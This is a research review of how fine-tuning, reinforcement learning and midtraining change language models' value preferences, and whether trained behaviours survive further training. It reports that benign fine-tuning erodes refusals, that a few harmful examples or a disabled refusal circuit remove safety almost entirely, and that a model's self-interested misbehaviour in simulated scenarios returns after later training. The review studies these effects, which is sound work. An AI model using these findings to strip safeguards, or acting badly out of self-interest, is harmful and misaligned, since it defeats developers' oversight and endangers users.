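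The experiment applied SFT to Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini is a released assistant, so its initial preferences reflect OpenAI's post-training. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a model's existing leaning, which may come from post-training as well as pretraining.

All three models learned to choose the trained side on nearly every new question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Llama did so in all twelve of its runs, including those where it had initially preferred the other side. The change took so little training that starting from the opposite preference can't have added much. The change also carried over from multiple-choice questions to answers in Llama's own words. After 48 multiple-choice training prompts, these answers averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is strongly on the trained side.

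Training also reversed stronger leanings. Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. The starting model gave the liberal majority's answer 82% of the time. After SFT on 345 questions, the liberal and conservative copies gave their own group's answer 93% of the time on average. The liberal copy can't have scored above 100%, so the conservative copy must have risen from 18% to at least 86%.

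*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers that slanted either right or left. Both versions also shifted on unrelated topics, such as criminal justice, by similar amounts in opposite directions. The original model seems to have leaned left, because even training on balanced answers moved it to the right.

However, moving a model equally far in two directions doesn't prove that both directions are equally difficult. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used prompts to steer seven leading models. Prompts for right-wing economics moved them by 52 points on average and prompts for left-wing economics by 38. But six of the seven started on the left, so they had more room to move right. A fair comparison needs to report how close each model came to its target as well as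 how far it moved.

If a model's initial leaning still influenced it after training, its remaining errors should tend in that direction. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained separate models to answer political questions as particular Swiss election candidates would. On average, the trained models were more conservative than the candidates, with no clear bias to the left or right. Earlier studies had mostly found that language models lean left and libertarian, so these errors don't look like a return to the initial leaning.

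### How much reward it takes to overturn a preference

With RLHF, the initial preference mattered more. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama at different settings of β, where a higher β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a β of 10, Llama kept its original preference on four of the values, whichever side the reward favoured. These models gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only about 19%, so the measured preferences are unreliable. But the tilting formula predicts this pattern when the reward is too weak to outweigh the original log-odds.

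Stronger pressure did reverse the preferences. Llama initially preferred equality to hierarchy and cooperation to competition. The copy trained toward hierarchy came to prefer it once β reached 50, whereas the copy trained toward competition needed a β of 200. This might suggest that Llama's initial preference for cooperation was stronger than its preference for equality, but the rewards also differed. The typical reward gap was 0.42 in favour of hierarchy and only 0.08 in favour of competition.

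According to the formula, the log-odds should change by β times the reward gap. That comes to 21 nats for hierarchy at a β of 50 and 16 nats for competition at a β of 200. At the next lower settings, 20 and 100, the change should be about 8 nats for both, and neither copy switched. So competition's weaker reward accounts for most of the difference in the β at which the two copies switched. The calculation is rough, because training may have stopped short of the optimum and each setting had only one run. The competition copy also failed to switch at a β of 1,000.

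### Losing the other point of view

Training a model to prefer one view also made it worse at adopting the other when asked. Dierking and colleagues gave the model one side of a value as a principle and told it to answer accordingly. They counted a question as a success only if the model could follow each side when told to. Llama's success rate fell from 88% to 27% after 48 training prompts, and to about 1% by the end of training.

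The model might still have been able to identify which answer fitted the instruction but not chosen it, or it might have lost that ability. To test this, the researchers described a principle and asked only which of the two answers matched it. Llama identified the matching answer for both sides on 76% of questions before training and 11% afterwards. On most questions where it failed to follow an instruction, it also failed to identify the matching answer.

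But Llama could still argue for the opposing view to some extent. When the researchers removed the two options and asked it to argue for that view in its own words, its answers scored 5.1 out of 7 for following the instruction, down from 6.3. The training may have partly taught it to pick the trained side whenever it was given two options.

For the five values on which Llama had a clear initial preference, its ability to follow both views declined faster when training went against that preference. One possible reason is that this training had to move the model further, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a model moves is a good predictor of forgetting. Large losses aren't inevitable, though. With DPO at low pressure, GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained side by default but could still follow both views on more than 80% of questions.

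A short round of SFT on matching answers to principles restored most of what Llama had lost. It could then follow both views on 95% of questions, while still choosing the trained side by default on 90%. The researchers hadn't trained it to follow instructions, although the matching prompts and the instruction prompts had similar wording.

The trained preference weakened noticeably in two of the twelve copies, to 74% in the one trained toward competition and 35% in the one trained toward short-term goals. Both had been trained against Llama's initial leaning. Their results are weak evidence that the old preference survived, because these copies gave less than 20% of their probability to the letters A and B, which the test uses to measure preferences. The copies trained toward hierarchy and toward restraint, also against Llama's leaning, gave the letters at least half of their probability,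 and their trained preferences held at 92% or more.

### A few examples against millions of tokens

Baines and colleagues created the initial leaning themselves, through midtraining. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. It can follow a charter that shares out work fairly or pick the cheapest crew to maximise profit. They midtrained models on documents about one kind of dispatcher, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In some versions, they replaced 164 of these examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer followed one of them.

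The collapse from 90% to 13% described earlier was in GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model midtrained on the charter. The reverse case was less dramatic. When Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM on profit and added 164 charter examples, its rate of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%, with 38% for the charter. Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model, reversed fully in both directions. The table gives its choices in new cases where the motives conflicted, with the charter's share first and profit's second:

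| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 164 charter examples | 164 profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 75% / 20% | 91% / 6% | 5% / 93% |
| Unrelated text | 43% / 47% | 85% / 11% | 10% / 86% |
| Profit | 12% / 84% | 78% / 17% | 3% / 96% |

The model midtrained on unrelated text had almost no preference, and the 164 examples multiplied its odds of making the demonstrated choice by about eight in either direction. The examples multiplied the odds by only four or five when they agreed with the midtraining, but by about 30 for the charter and 70 for profit when they went against it. SFT probably has this effect because its training signal is stronger when the model assigns the demonstrated response a lower probability.

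Each experiment was run only once, and 190 million tokens about an invented charter may create a much weaker leaning than trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the amount of earlier data largely determines how well a behaviour resists change. A few examples were enough because only they showed which motive to follow when the motives conflicted.

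The 164 profit examples changed GLM's behaviour without erasing its knowledge of the charter. With or without them, the charter-trained model scored about the same on a quiz about the charter and was about equally likely to say that it preferred following rules to making money.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of midtraining, even when Baines and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 models for correct choices only in cases where both motives favoured the same option. When the models answered without reasoning first, the one midtrained on the charter followed it only eight percentage points more often than the control model, and both mostly chose profit. With reasoning turned on, the charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew.

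### When a behaviour is too rare to reinforce

The models in these experiments could give either answer from the start, but reinforcement learning can't reward a behaviour that never appears. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the key fails by chance, and in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. A good player tries the key again after one failure but switches to the hammer after enough failures.

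The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching in time. When players switched in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, reinforcement learning usually taught the model to switch. When players switched in at most 1 of 232, all 90 runs failed, and the model became even less likely to switch because training kept rewarding the key.

This kind of reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If one attempt has probability q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

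1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, a model had an even chance of learning the behaviour with about 35 successful groups, a one-in-ten chance with 10 and a nine-in-ten chance with 80. With 16 attempts per group, a behaviour that succeeds 30% of the time would produce 35 successful groups almost immediately, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time would need about 2,200 groups to do so.

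With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions, so the failures were partly due to too little training. The figure of 35 applies to these games and this training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. But the number of successful groups remained at least as good a predictor as the number of attempts or problems when the model size, learning rate or optimiser changed.

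Larger models also seem to need to show a behaviour occasionally before training can reinforce it. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes models trained to use physical mechanisms through reinforcement learning, usually after seeing a few examples. Among the cases with examples, the models learned the mechanism in all 22 where they had used it in at least 2% of attempts before reinforcement learning. Rates below 0.5% didn't predict success. The researchers found the 2% cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

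SFT can provide the foothold with few examples if the model already has the ability. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a few examples brought out most of a behaviour that the base model already had, and that the behaviour carried over to new cases. This did not happen with the entries of a table the model had never seen, because the model had to learn the content itself.

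### Choosing an option and recognising an occasion

Training reversed models' choices about values and trading crews much more easily than it taught models when to answer "I don't know". Models rarely gave that answer at first, but this explains only part of the difference, since changing the reward took Granite from never giving it on medical questions to always giving it.

The tasks themselves differ in whether a model can make the same kind of choice every time. Each CDEval question supplies two fluent answers, and a model trained toward competition can always pick the competitive one. The profit-seeking dispatcher can likewise always pick the cheapest crew. But a model that always says "I don't know" is useless, so it has to recognise when that answer is appropriate.

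Models can learn when a behaviour is called for if the prompt contains the evidence. In the chest game, with a lock that rarely changes, reinforcement learning lowered the probability of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10% after the key had failed once, and raised it from 56% to 77% after the key had failed twice. Both changes were toward the better choice. The prompt showed how many times the key had failed, and the model had already learned in pretraining to respond to that number.

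Even visible evidence may not be enough if the fine-tuning examples leave out a type of case. Baines and colleagues' midtraining documents covered all seven rules of their charter, but their fine-tuning examples used only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. On cases that depended on the other two, midtraining on the charter raised GLM's success rate only from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

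This makes refusal easier to train than admitting ignorance, since a harmful request usually contains signs of harm. But a question about an obscure person's birthday can have the same form as one about a celebrity's. Correcting a user poses a similar problem, because the model must detect the disagreement and also determine who is right.

None of these experiments kept the trained phrase the same and changed only when the model should say it. Researchers could train one copy of a model to say "I don't know" to every question about chemistry, and another to say it whenever the original model would have answered wrongly, using the same number of examples for each. If the phrase's low starting probability is the main obstacle, both copies should struggle. If recognising when to say it is harder, the chemistry copy should learn quickly and the other should make many more mistakes on new subjects.

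## What survives when a model is trained further

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own material, such as customer-service transcripts or exam questions, and this can weaken behaviours that the material doesn't cover. If what a model learned in pretraining causes these losses, behaviours that conflict with it should be lost first, and the model should drift back towards its pretrained behaviour even when the new data don't encourage this. There is some evidence of this drift. But the variety of the earlier training, the form of the new data and the training method also affect how much a model loses, and they can matter more than what it learned in pretraining.

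### Harmless data and refusal

The best-known case is refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, a single pass through ordinary instruction data. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday requests with helpful answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, trains a model to discuss images. The researchers then sent the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. This table shows how often a response got the worst rating:

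| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved Llama 2's chat model only part of the way back to its base model, which gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time in later tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues. The chat model's harmful response rate rose about a quarter of the way to the base model's rate in percentage points, and nearly two-thirds of the way in log-odds. The log-odds figure is rough because the chat model's starting rate of 0.3% represents a single response out of 330.

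Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The damage also varied by topic, and refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these topics less well, or that the pretraining text may have been uneven. Only the second explanation would support the simple hypothesis, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

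### Where the finding stands now

Later studies have confirmed the effect, but its size varies widely. At one extreme, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the rate of unsafe answers rose as high as 85.7%. General ability fell much less, with accuracy on a set of science questions dropping by about 10%. Random examples, and examples whose training signal conflicted little with safety, did comparable damage, although some earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual high-conflict examples.

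A few safety examples restored the lost refusals, and a fixed refusal-style opening cut unsafe answers by 50% without any training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents harm internally but no longer turns this into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that take audio input, where fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. The effect of the refusal-style opening is weak evidence for this conclusion, though, because a similar opening also worked on base Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training.

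At the other extreme, harmless fine-tuning sometimes made models safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four assistants on tasks with checkable answers. For each task, they kept the version with the highest accuracy, as a developer probably would. They then sent the models 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the responses. These are the percentages it judged unsafe:

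| Model | Before | GSM8K (maths) | Science10k (worked answers) | ARC (one-letter answers) | BoolQ (yes/no answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two large increases after training on ARC are misleading. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter also tended to answer harmful requests with one letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless responses as unsafe. Qwen3 4B's improvement after training on BoolQ may also be misleading, since a one-word answer neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it.

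In most cases, unsafe answers became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then rarer again. This is hard to reconcile with a steady pull towards pretraining, which should do more damage as training continues. But the later fall may not mean that the models regained their refusals. Qi and colleagues also found that extra passes through Alpaca didn't necessarily make a model more harmful, and they suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests.

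The choice of test can reverse the result. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on the same maths dataset made it substantially less safe, although harmful data reduced safety more.

The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA delays the loss of refusal, but protects less as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. Guo and colleagues also did the safety training themselves, and it may have been less thorough than Meta's or Alibaba's.

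### Training backwards and forwards

None of this shows that the prior causes the loss. Ji and colleagues' elasticity theorem predicts a pull towards pretraining, and they looked for it in two experiments. The first tested for resistance, their term for a model being easier to train back towards its pretrained state than away from it.

Researchers fine-tuned three base Llama models separately on each of three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. Each checkpoint then answered a set of new prompts. The researchers trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards). The training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and third checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, for example, it was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards. The differences were much smaller on safety data, at most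 about 5% in the two Llama 2 models.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model has less far to go. If a checkpoint's answers are random samples from its own probabilities, another model's expected loss on them is

loss = entropy of the answers + KL(checkpoint that wrote them ‖ model in training)

The loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the KL divergence. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is even to the checkpoint that wrote it, so only the KL divergence measures the difference between the two models. If the first checkpoint's answers had an entropy of 0.15 per token, the third's had 0.22, and the KL divergence were 0.015 in both directions, the losses would be 0.165 backwards and 0.235 forwards. Those are almost exactly the reported figures, and they would arise without any pull.

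These entropies are invented, and earlier checkpoints may not write more predictable text. But Ji and colleagues report only the total loss. They could have removed the ambiguity by measuring each checkpoint's loss on its own answers and subtracting that from the total. Even then, a difference could have another cause. The third checkpoint had already been through the first checkpoint's state, but not the reverse, so going back could be easier because the model is relearning something recent, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

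### More safety training and a faster fall

Ji and colleagues' second experiment tested what they call rebound. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off.

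A tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour could produce this pattern, but so could training on the unsafe examples. A model with more safety training gives unsafe text a lower probability, so SFT on that text produces larger updates. This explains a faster fall, but it doesn't easily explain why that model should end up worse.

Rebound was also stronger in larger models, and in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, that had more pretraining (the checkpoints ranged from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama result is the closest Ji and colleagues come to varying the supposed cause. But larger models and models with more pretraining may learn any new behaviour, including an unsafe one, from fewer examples. If so, they should also have learned the safe behaviour faster.

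### Opposing data and unrelated data

Training a safe model on unsafe examples can't isolate the supposed pull back towards pretrained behaviour, because the examples push the model in the same direction. Isolating it requires later training data that favour neither safe nor unsafe behaviour.

Huang and colleagues used both kinds of data. In their runs with opposing data, safe models trained on unsafe answers and misaligned models trained on benign ones quickly returned to their original rates, however long the first stage had lasted. This result fits Ji and colleagues' theory, Huang and colleagues' own theory, and ordinary learning from the new examples.

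In their other, more informative experiment, they used four datasets to teach Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse, ranging from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. They then trained each model further, either on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a dataset that has little to do with safety. In both cases, models that had learned from narrower sets of refusals lost safety faster, even when compared from the same starting safety rate. The four versions of each model came from the same base model, so a difference in priors can't explain this result.

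Alpaca isn't completely neutral, however, because it shows an assistant complying with request after request. Huang and colleagues had also trained all their base models on Alpaca before teaching them to refuse, so using it again returned the models to familiar data. The comparison between narrow and varied refusals still holds, since every version received the same further training. But we can't attribute the overall loss of refusals to a pull that operates regardless of the data.

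Qwen3-8B was left out of the safety tests because its published base model already seemed to have safety training. Including it would have been a useful comparison, because if the prior determines how much refusal a model loses, a model whose prior already favours refusal should lose less under the same training.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of the drift. They fine-tuned assistants on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly. One selection had the examples with the largest gradients, which change the model's weights most, and another had examples with gradients near the median. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the high-gradient examples, but only to 5.8% with the near-median ones.

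They then estimated how far each fine-tuned model was from its pretrained and aligned versions, using KL divergence:

| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | High gradient | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Moderate gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | High gradient | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Moderate gradient | 0.68 | 0.06 |

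The models that lost the most safety were also closest to their pretrained versions. This is better evidence of a return to pretrained behaviour than a lower refusal rate alone, because a model could stop refusing without becoming more like its pretrained version in other ways.

But the examples may have caused the move. The high-gradient ones were mostly short-answer tasks, where the aligned model would have written a longer answer. If a base model tends to answer more briefly, learning to answer briefly will make an assistant resemble it. The gradients of these examples also pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than those of moderate examples. The correlations were 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer, and there was no clear effect in the middle layers.

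### Learning the same thing twice

Some effects of earlier training can remain after later training removes a behaviour from a model's answers. Huang and colleagues showed this by adding a third stage to their experiments. They first trained models to be safe, varying the length of training, and then reversed that training. For each model, they picked the checkpoint whose safety rate was closest to the model's original rate and trained it to be safe again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned. The same happened with misaligned behaviour and with positive and negative film reviews.

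This supports Huang and colleagues' prediction over the simple reading of elasticity. It also weakens the idea that regression restores the prior. A model can match its original average even though its underlying probabilities have changed, and those changes affect how it responds to more training.

The effect applies to unwanted behaviours too. Models that had been misaligned and then recovered needed only a few steps of bad training to become misaligned again. A developer who checked only a recovered model's answers would miss this.

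### Washing out a trained behaviour

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether a desired behaviour survives further harmless training. They used Qwen3-32B models from *Model Spec Midtraining*, whose fine-tuning taught a philosophy of impermanence. The aim was to make the models less likely to act badly out of self-interest in simulated scenarios. The original Qwen3-32B acted badly in roughly 40–46% of these, and the version with only the philosophical SFT did so in about 10%. That training had also lowered its score on GPQA, a difficult science test, from about 70% to 46%.

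The researchers then gave this model further SFT on generic requests paired with Qwen3-32B's own answers. Its GPQA score recovered, but its bad behaviour returned. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement in behaviour. A second model, which had also been trained on documents about the philosophy during midtraining, lost at most 39%. Each model had only one run, so the exact percentages could easily change.

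The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers into the philosophical SFT from the start, the model behaved badly in 4% of scenarios and scored 69% on GPQA. In an older run that added such answers afterwards, the GPQA score recovered just as well, but bad behaviour returned to about its original level. Models trained on the mixture from the start also kept more of the desired behaviour when they were trained further.

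This experiment comes close to the test that would best distinguish a return to the prior from instability caused by narrow training. The model was already slightly more likely than not to behave well in these scenarios. Training made good behaviour much more likely, and later training on unrelated requests brought the rate most of the way back to where it started, but not past it. We would expect this pattern if the model were being pulled back towards its starting point. But the later training used Qwen's own answers to the requests, and imitating those answers could make the model more like the original Qwen in other ways. A fairer test would use unrelated text from a source that resembles neither the original model nor the trained one.

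This experiment also started from a model that had already been through post-training, the released assistant Qwen3-32B. It therefore shows a partial return to an earlier assistant and can't show a pull towards pretraining.

### Why rare traits seem more stable

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) measured how much a trait changes when the training data are unrelated to it. They fine-tuned five small assistants on number sequences or maths solutions and repeatedly checked how likely each was to name a given animal as its favourite. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more during training, with a correlation of 0.83 for maths and 0.87 for number sequences.

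At first sight, this contradicts the simple hypothesis, because the traits that the models already favoured were the less stable ones. But a probability near zero has little room to vary. The table shows what happens when the log-odds of a trait move by 0.5 nats in either direction:

| Starting probability | After a fall of 0.5 nats | After a rise of 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
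| 20% | 13% | 29% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

The change in log-odds is the same in every row, but the 20% trait moves across a range of 16 percentage points and the 0.1% trait across a tenth of a point. The difference comes from the factor of p(1 − p) in the theory. For a rare trait, this factor is close to p, so the spread in probability is about p times the spread in log-odds.

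In the maths runs, the spread in probability grew by 0.074 for each unit of starting probability. If the fitted line passes close to zero, this is roughly what we would expect if the log-odds fluctuated by the same amount, about 0.07 nats, for every animal. The correlation is therefore not evidence that likely traits are less stable in any other sense. Nor is it evidence that rare traits resist change, because a small change in probability can be a large relative change.

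The direction of the drift matters more for the simple hypothesis, and Yanagisawa and colleagues found no consistent direction. Some animals became more likely, some less, and some rose briefly before falling back. The drift was also tiny compared with the loss of about 4 nats in Llama 2's refusal after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Animal preferences are a very different kind of trait, but random drift of this size couldn't explain that loss. Something in the data, the training or the model must push refusal consistently downwards.

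### How well the prior predicts regression

The pretraining prior seems to predict the direction in which a behaviour will change better than the speed. When models are trained further on generic data, they often move back towards an earlier state, and for refusal that usually means refusing less. Bach and colleagues' distances and the wash-out experiment both fit this pattern, but the researchers did not rule out in either case that the new data resembled the earlier state.

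How fast a model loses refusal depends heavily on factors other than its prior. Models with the same prior lost refusal faster when they had learned it from a narrow set of examples. Larger training steps made the loss worse, while LoRA delayed it. The amount of later training doesn't reliably predict the loss, since a hundred examples can remove most refusals in one experiment and several passes through thousands of examples can leave them almost unchanged in another.

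Raising a behaviour's prior still seems to help it survive further training. In *Safety Pretraining*, refusals in the pretraining data reduced the harm from later maths training, and midtraining made the philosophical behaviour harder to remove with later training. But in both cases the extra documents also showed the behaviour in more varied settings. Nobody has yet raised a behaviour's prior while holding that variety fixed.

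The pretraining prior is a much poorer guide to whether a behaviour will survive when later training rewards or demonstrates something that competes with it. For example, reasoning training competes with abstention, and preference training competes with calibration. Almost all the experiments on drift used SFT and concerned refusal or misconduct. They don't show whether an assistant trained to correct its users would keep doing so after unrelated training, or whether reinforcement learning, which tends to change a model less than SFT does, would preserve that behaviour better.

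## Evidence from inside models: absent behaviours and unexpressed ones

A base model that doesn't show a behaviour may lack the means to produce it, or may have the means but seldom use them. The two cases can look identical in the model's answers, but the second should need much less training. Researchers have examined and altered what happens inside models, and have found that base models already have much of what they need to refuse requests, judge whether statements are true and give calibrated probabilities, though they may not use it.

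### An ability behind two tokens

Some unexpressed abilities are visible without looking inside the model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of OLMo 3 7B solved 42% of the maths problems in MATH-500. When they started each response with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. That training raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, only about three and a half doublings of the odds.

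The opening works because of the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in OLMo 3's midtraining mix. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mix and repeated the midtraining. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the new model solved 37% of the problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited mix. "Okay" still worked just as well in the new model, but the probability of the model writing it as the opening had fallen to about one in two million, so ordinary sampling would almost never reveal that it still worked.

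Other abilities are absent, not just unexpressed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions never learned to correct mistakes, and fine-tuning couldn't add this skill unless it lasted about as long as pretraining.

### Directions for character traits

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, called activations. Researchers can average the activations over texts that show a trait and subtract the average over texts that show its opposite. The difference is called a direction. Adding it to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, often strengthens the trait in the output.

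Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such directions in 17 checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. They studied evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex as, for example, cruel or kind, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

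Usable directions appeared within about the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Random directions of the same size had little effect on the traits.

The traits developed at different speeds. The evil direction reached its full effect almost as soon as the researchers could measure it, while the humour direction had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear earlier if they are common online and simple to express. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus 8B, so the weak effect in OLMo 3 may depend on the model or its data.

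Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished OLMo 3 assistant, although later ones generally worked better. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Post-training, mostly at the DPO stage, reduced the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy but didn't remove it. Apertus was a partial exception, because directions for evil from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

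A model can therefore represent sycophancy long before it sees any instruction data, but this does little to predict when the finished assistant will give way to a user. When Huang and Cai predicted which questions released models give way on, the base model's activations accounted for only about 7% of the remaining variation in OLMo 3 7B and 17–18% in the 32-billion-parameter version.

A direction that can steer a model also need not be what normally drives its behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three directions for evil, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and stories. No two had a similarity above 0.5, yet each made the model's output more evil.

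### Refusal before post-training

Disabling part of a model tests more directly what its behaviour depends on. Yu and colleagues did this with the three base models that refused between 16% and 48% of harmful questions. In each, they identified a refusal circuit, a small set of connected components that can produce refusals without the rest of the model. The circuits contained less than 1% of the models' parameters.

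With the circuit disabled, none of the models refused any of the questions. On HarmBench, the share of harmful answers rose from 33–48% to about 90%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components had a much smaller effect. The base models' refusals therefore depend on particular components that exist before post-training, and aren't just a by-product of rambling or incoherent text.

The test doesn't identify a single place where refusal happens. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that shared only 26% of their components, though each could produce refusals on its own. The search also favoured components whose removal would make the model comply, so some of the effect comes from how the researchers chose them. Each isolated circuit refused every harmful question, but might also refuse harmless ones.

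Post-training also appears to substantially change how a model refuses. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted refusal directions from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B and added them to the models' activations while the models answered harmless requests. The instruct version's own direction made it refuse every request, but the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The base model's direction made another version, post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning, refuse 85%.

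These results are compatible with what Yu and colleagues found when they trained Llama 3 8B to be safer. The model's refusal circuit changed gradually, and its similarity to the original circuit fell to about 60% after several checkpoints. Post-training may start from components that already produce refusals and reorganise them until the old direction no longer works.

The results for truth are different. Du and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the base model's activations to tell true statements from false ones worked about as well on the instruct model as a classifier trained on the instruct model's own activations. Truth directions from the base model could also switch the instruct model's verdict between "true" and "false" almost as effectively as the instruct model's own directions.

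### Representing something and saying it

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in the base version of Gemma 2 that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. The same features affect whether the chat version declines to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent an answer.

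Removing the "unknown" feature made the chat model decline to answer far less often. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model normally uses the feature. The base model already had this representation of ignorance before anyone trained it to decline questions, but post-training still had to connect it to declining.

Even a good connection wouldn't be enough for every question. A model may recognise a footballer's name without having learned the player's birthday, and a feature that tracks only familiar names wouldn't show that the birthday is missing. This could be one reason models trained to say "I don't know" often give that answer to the wrong questions.

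*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety share an internal commitment to refuse, and separate sharply only in the final layers. Training one could therefore affect the other, although they depend on different evidence.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured the gap between what models represent and what they answer. One test used true and false statements, some containing "not". Simple classifiers could label the negated statements as true or false almost perfectly from every model's activations. Several base models made little use of this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers.

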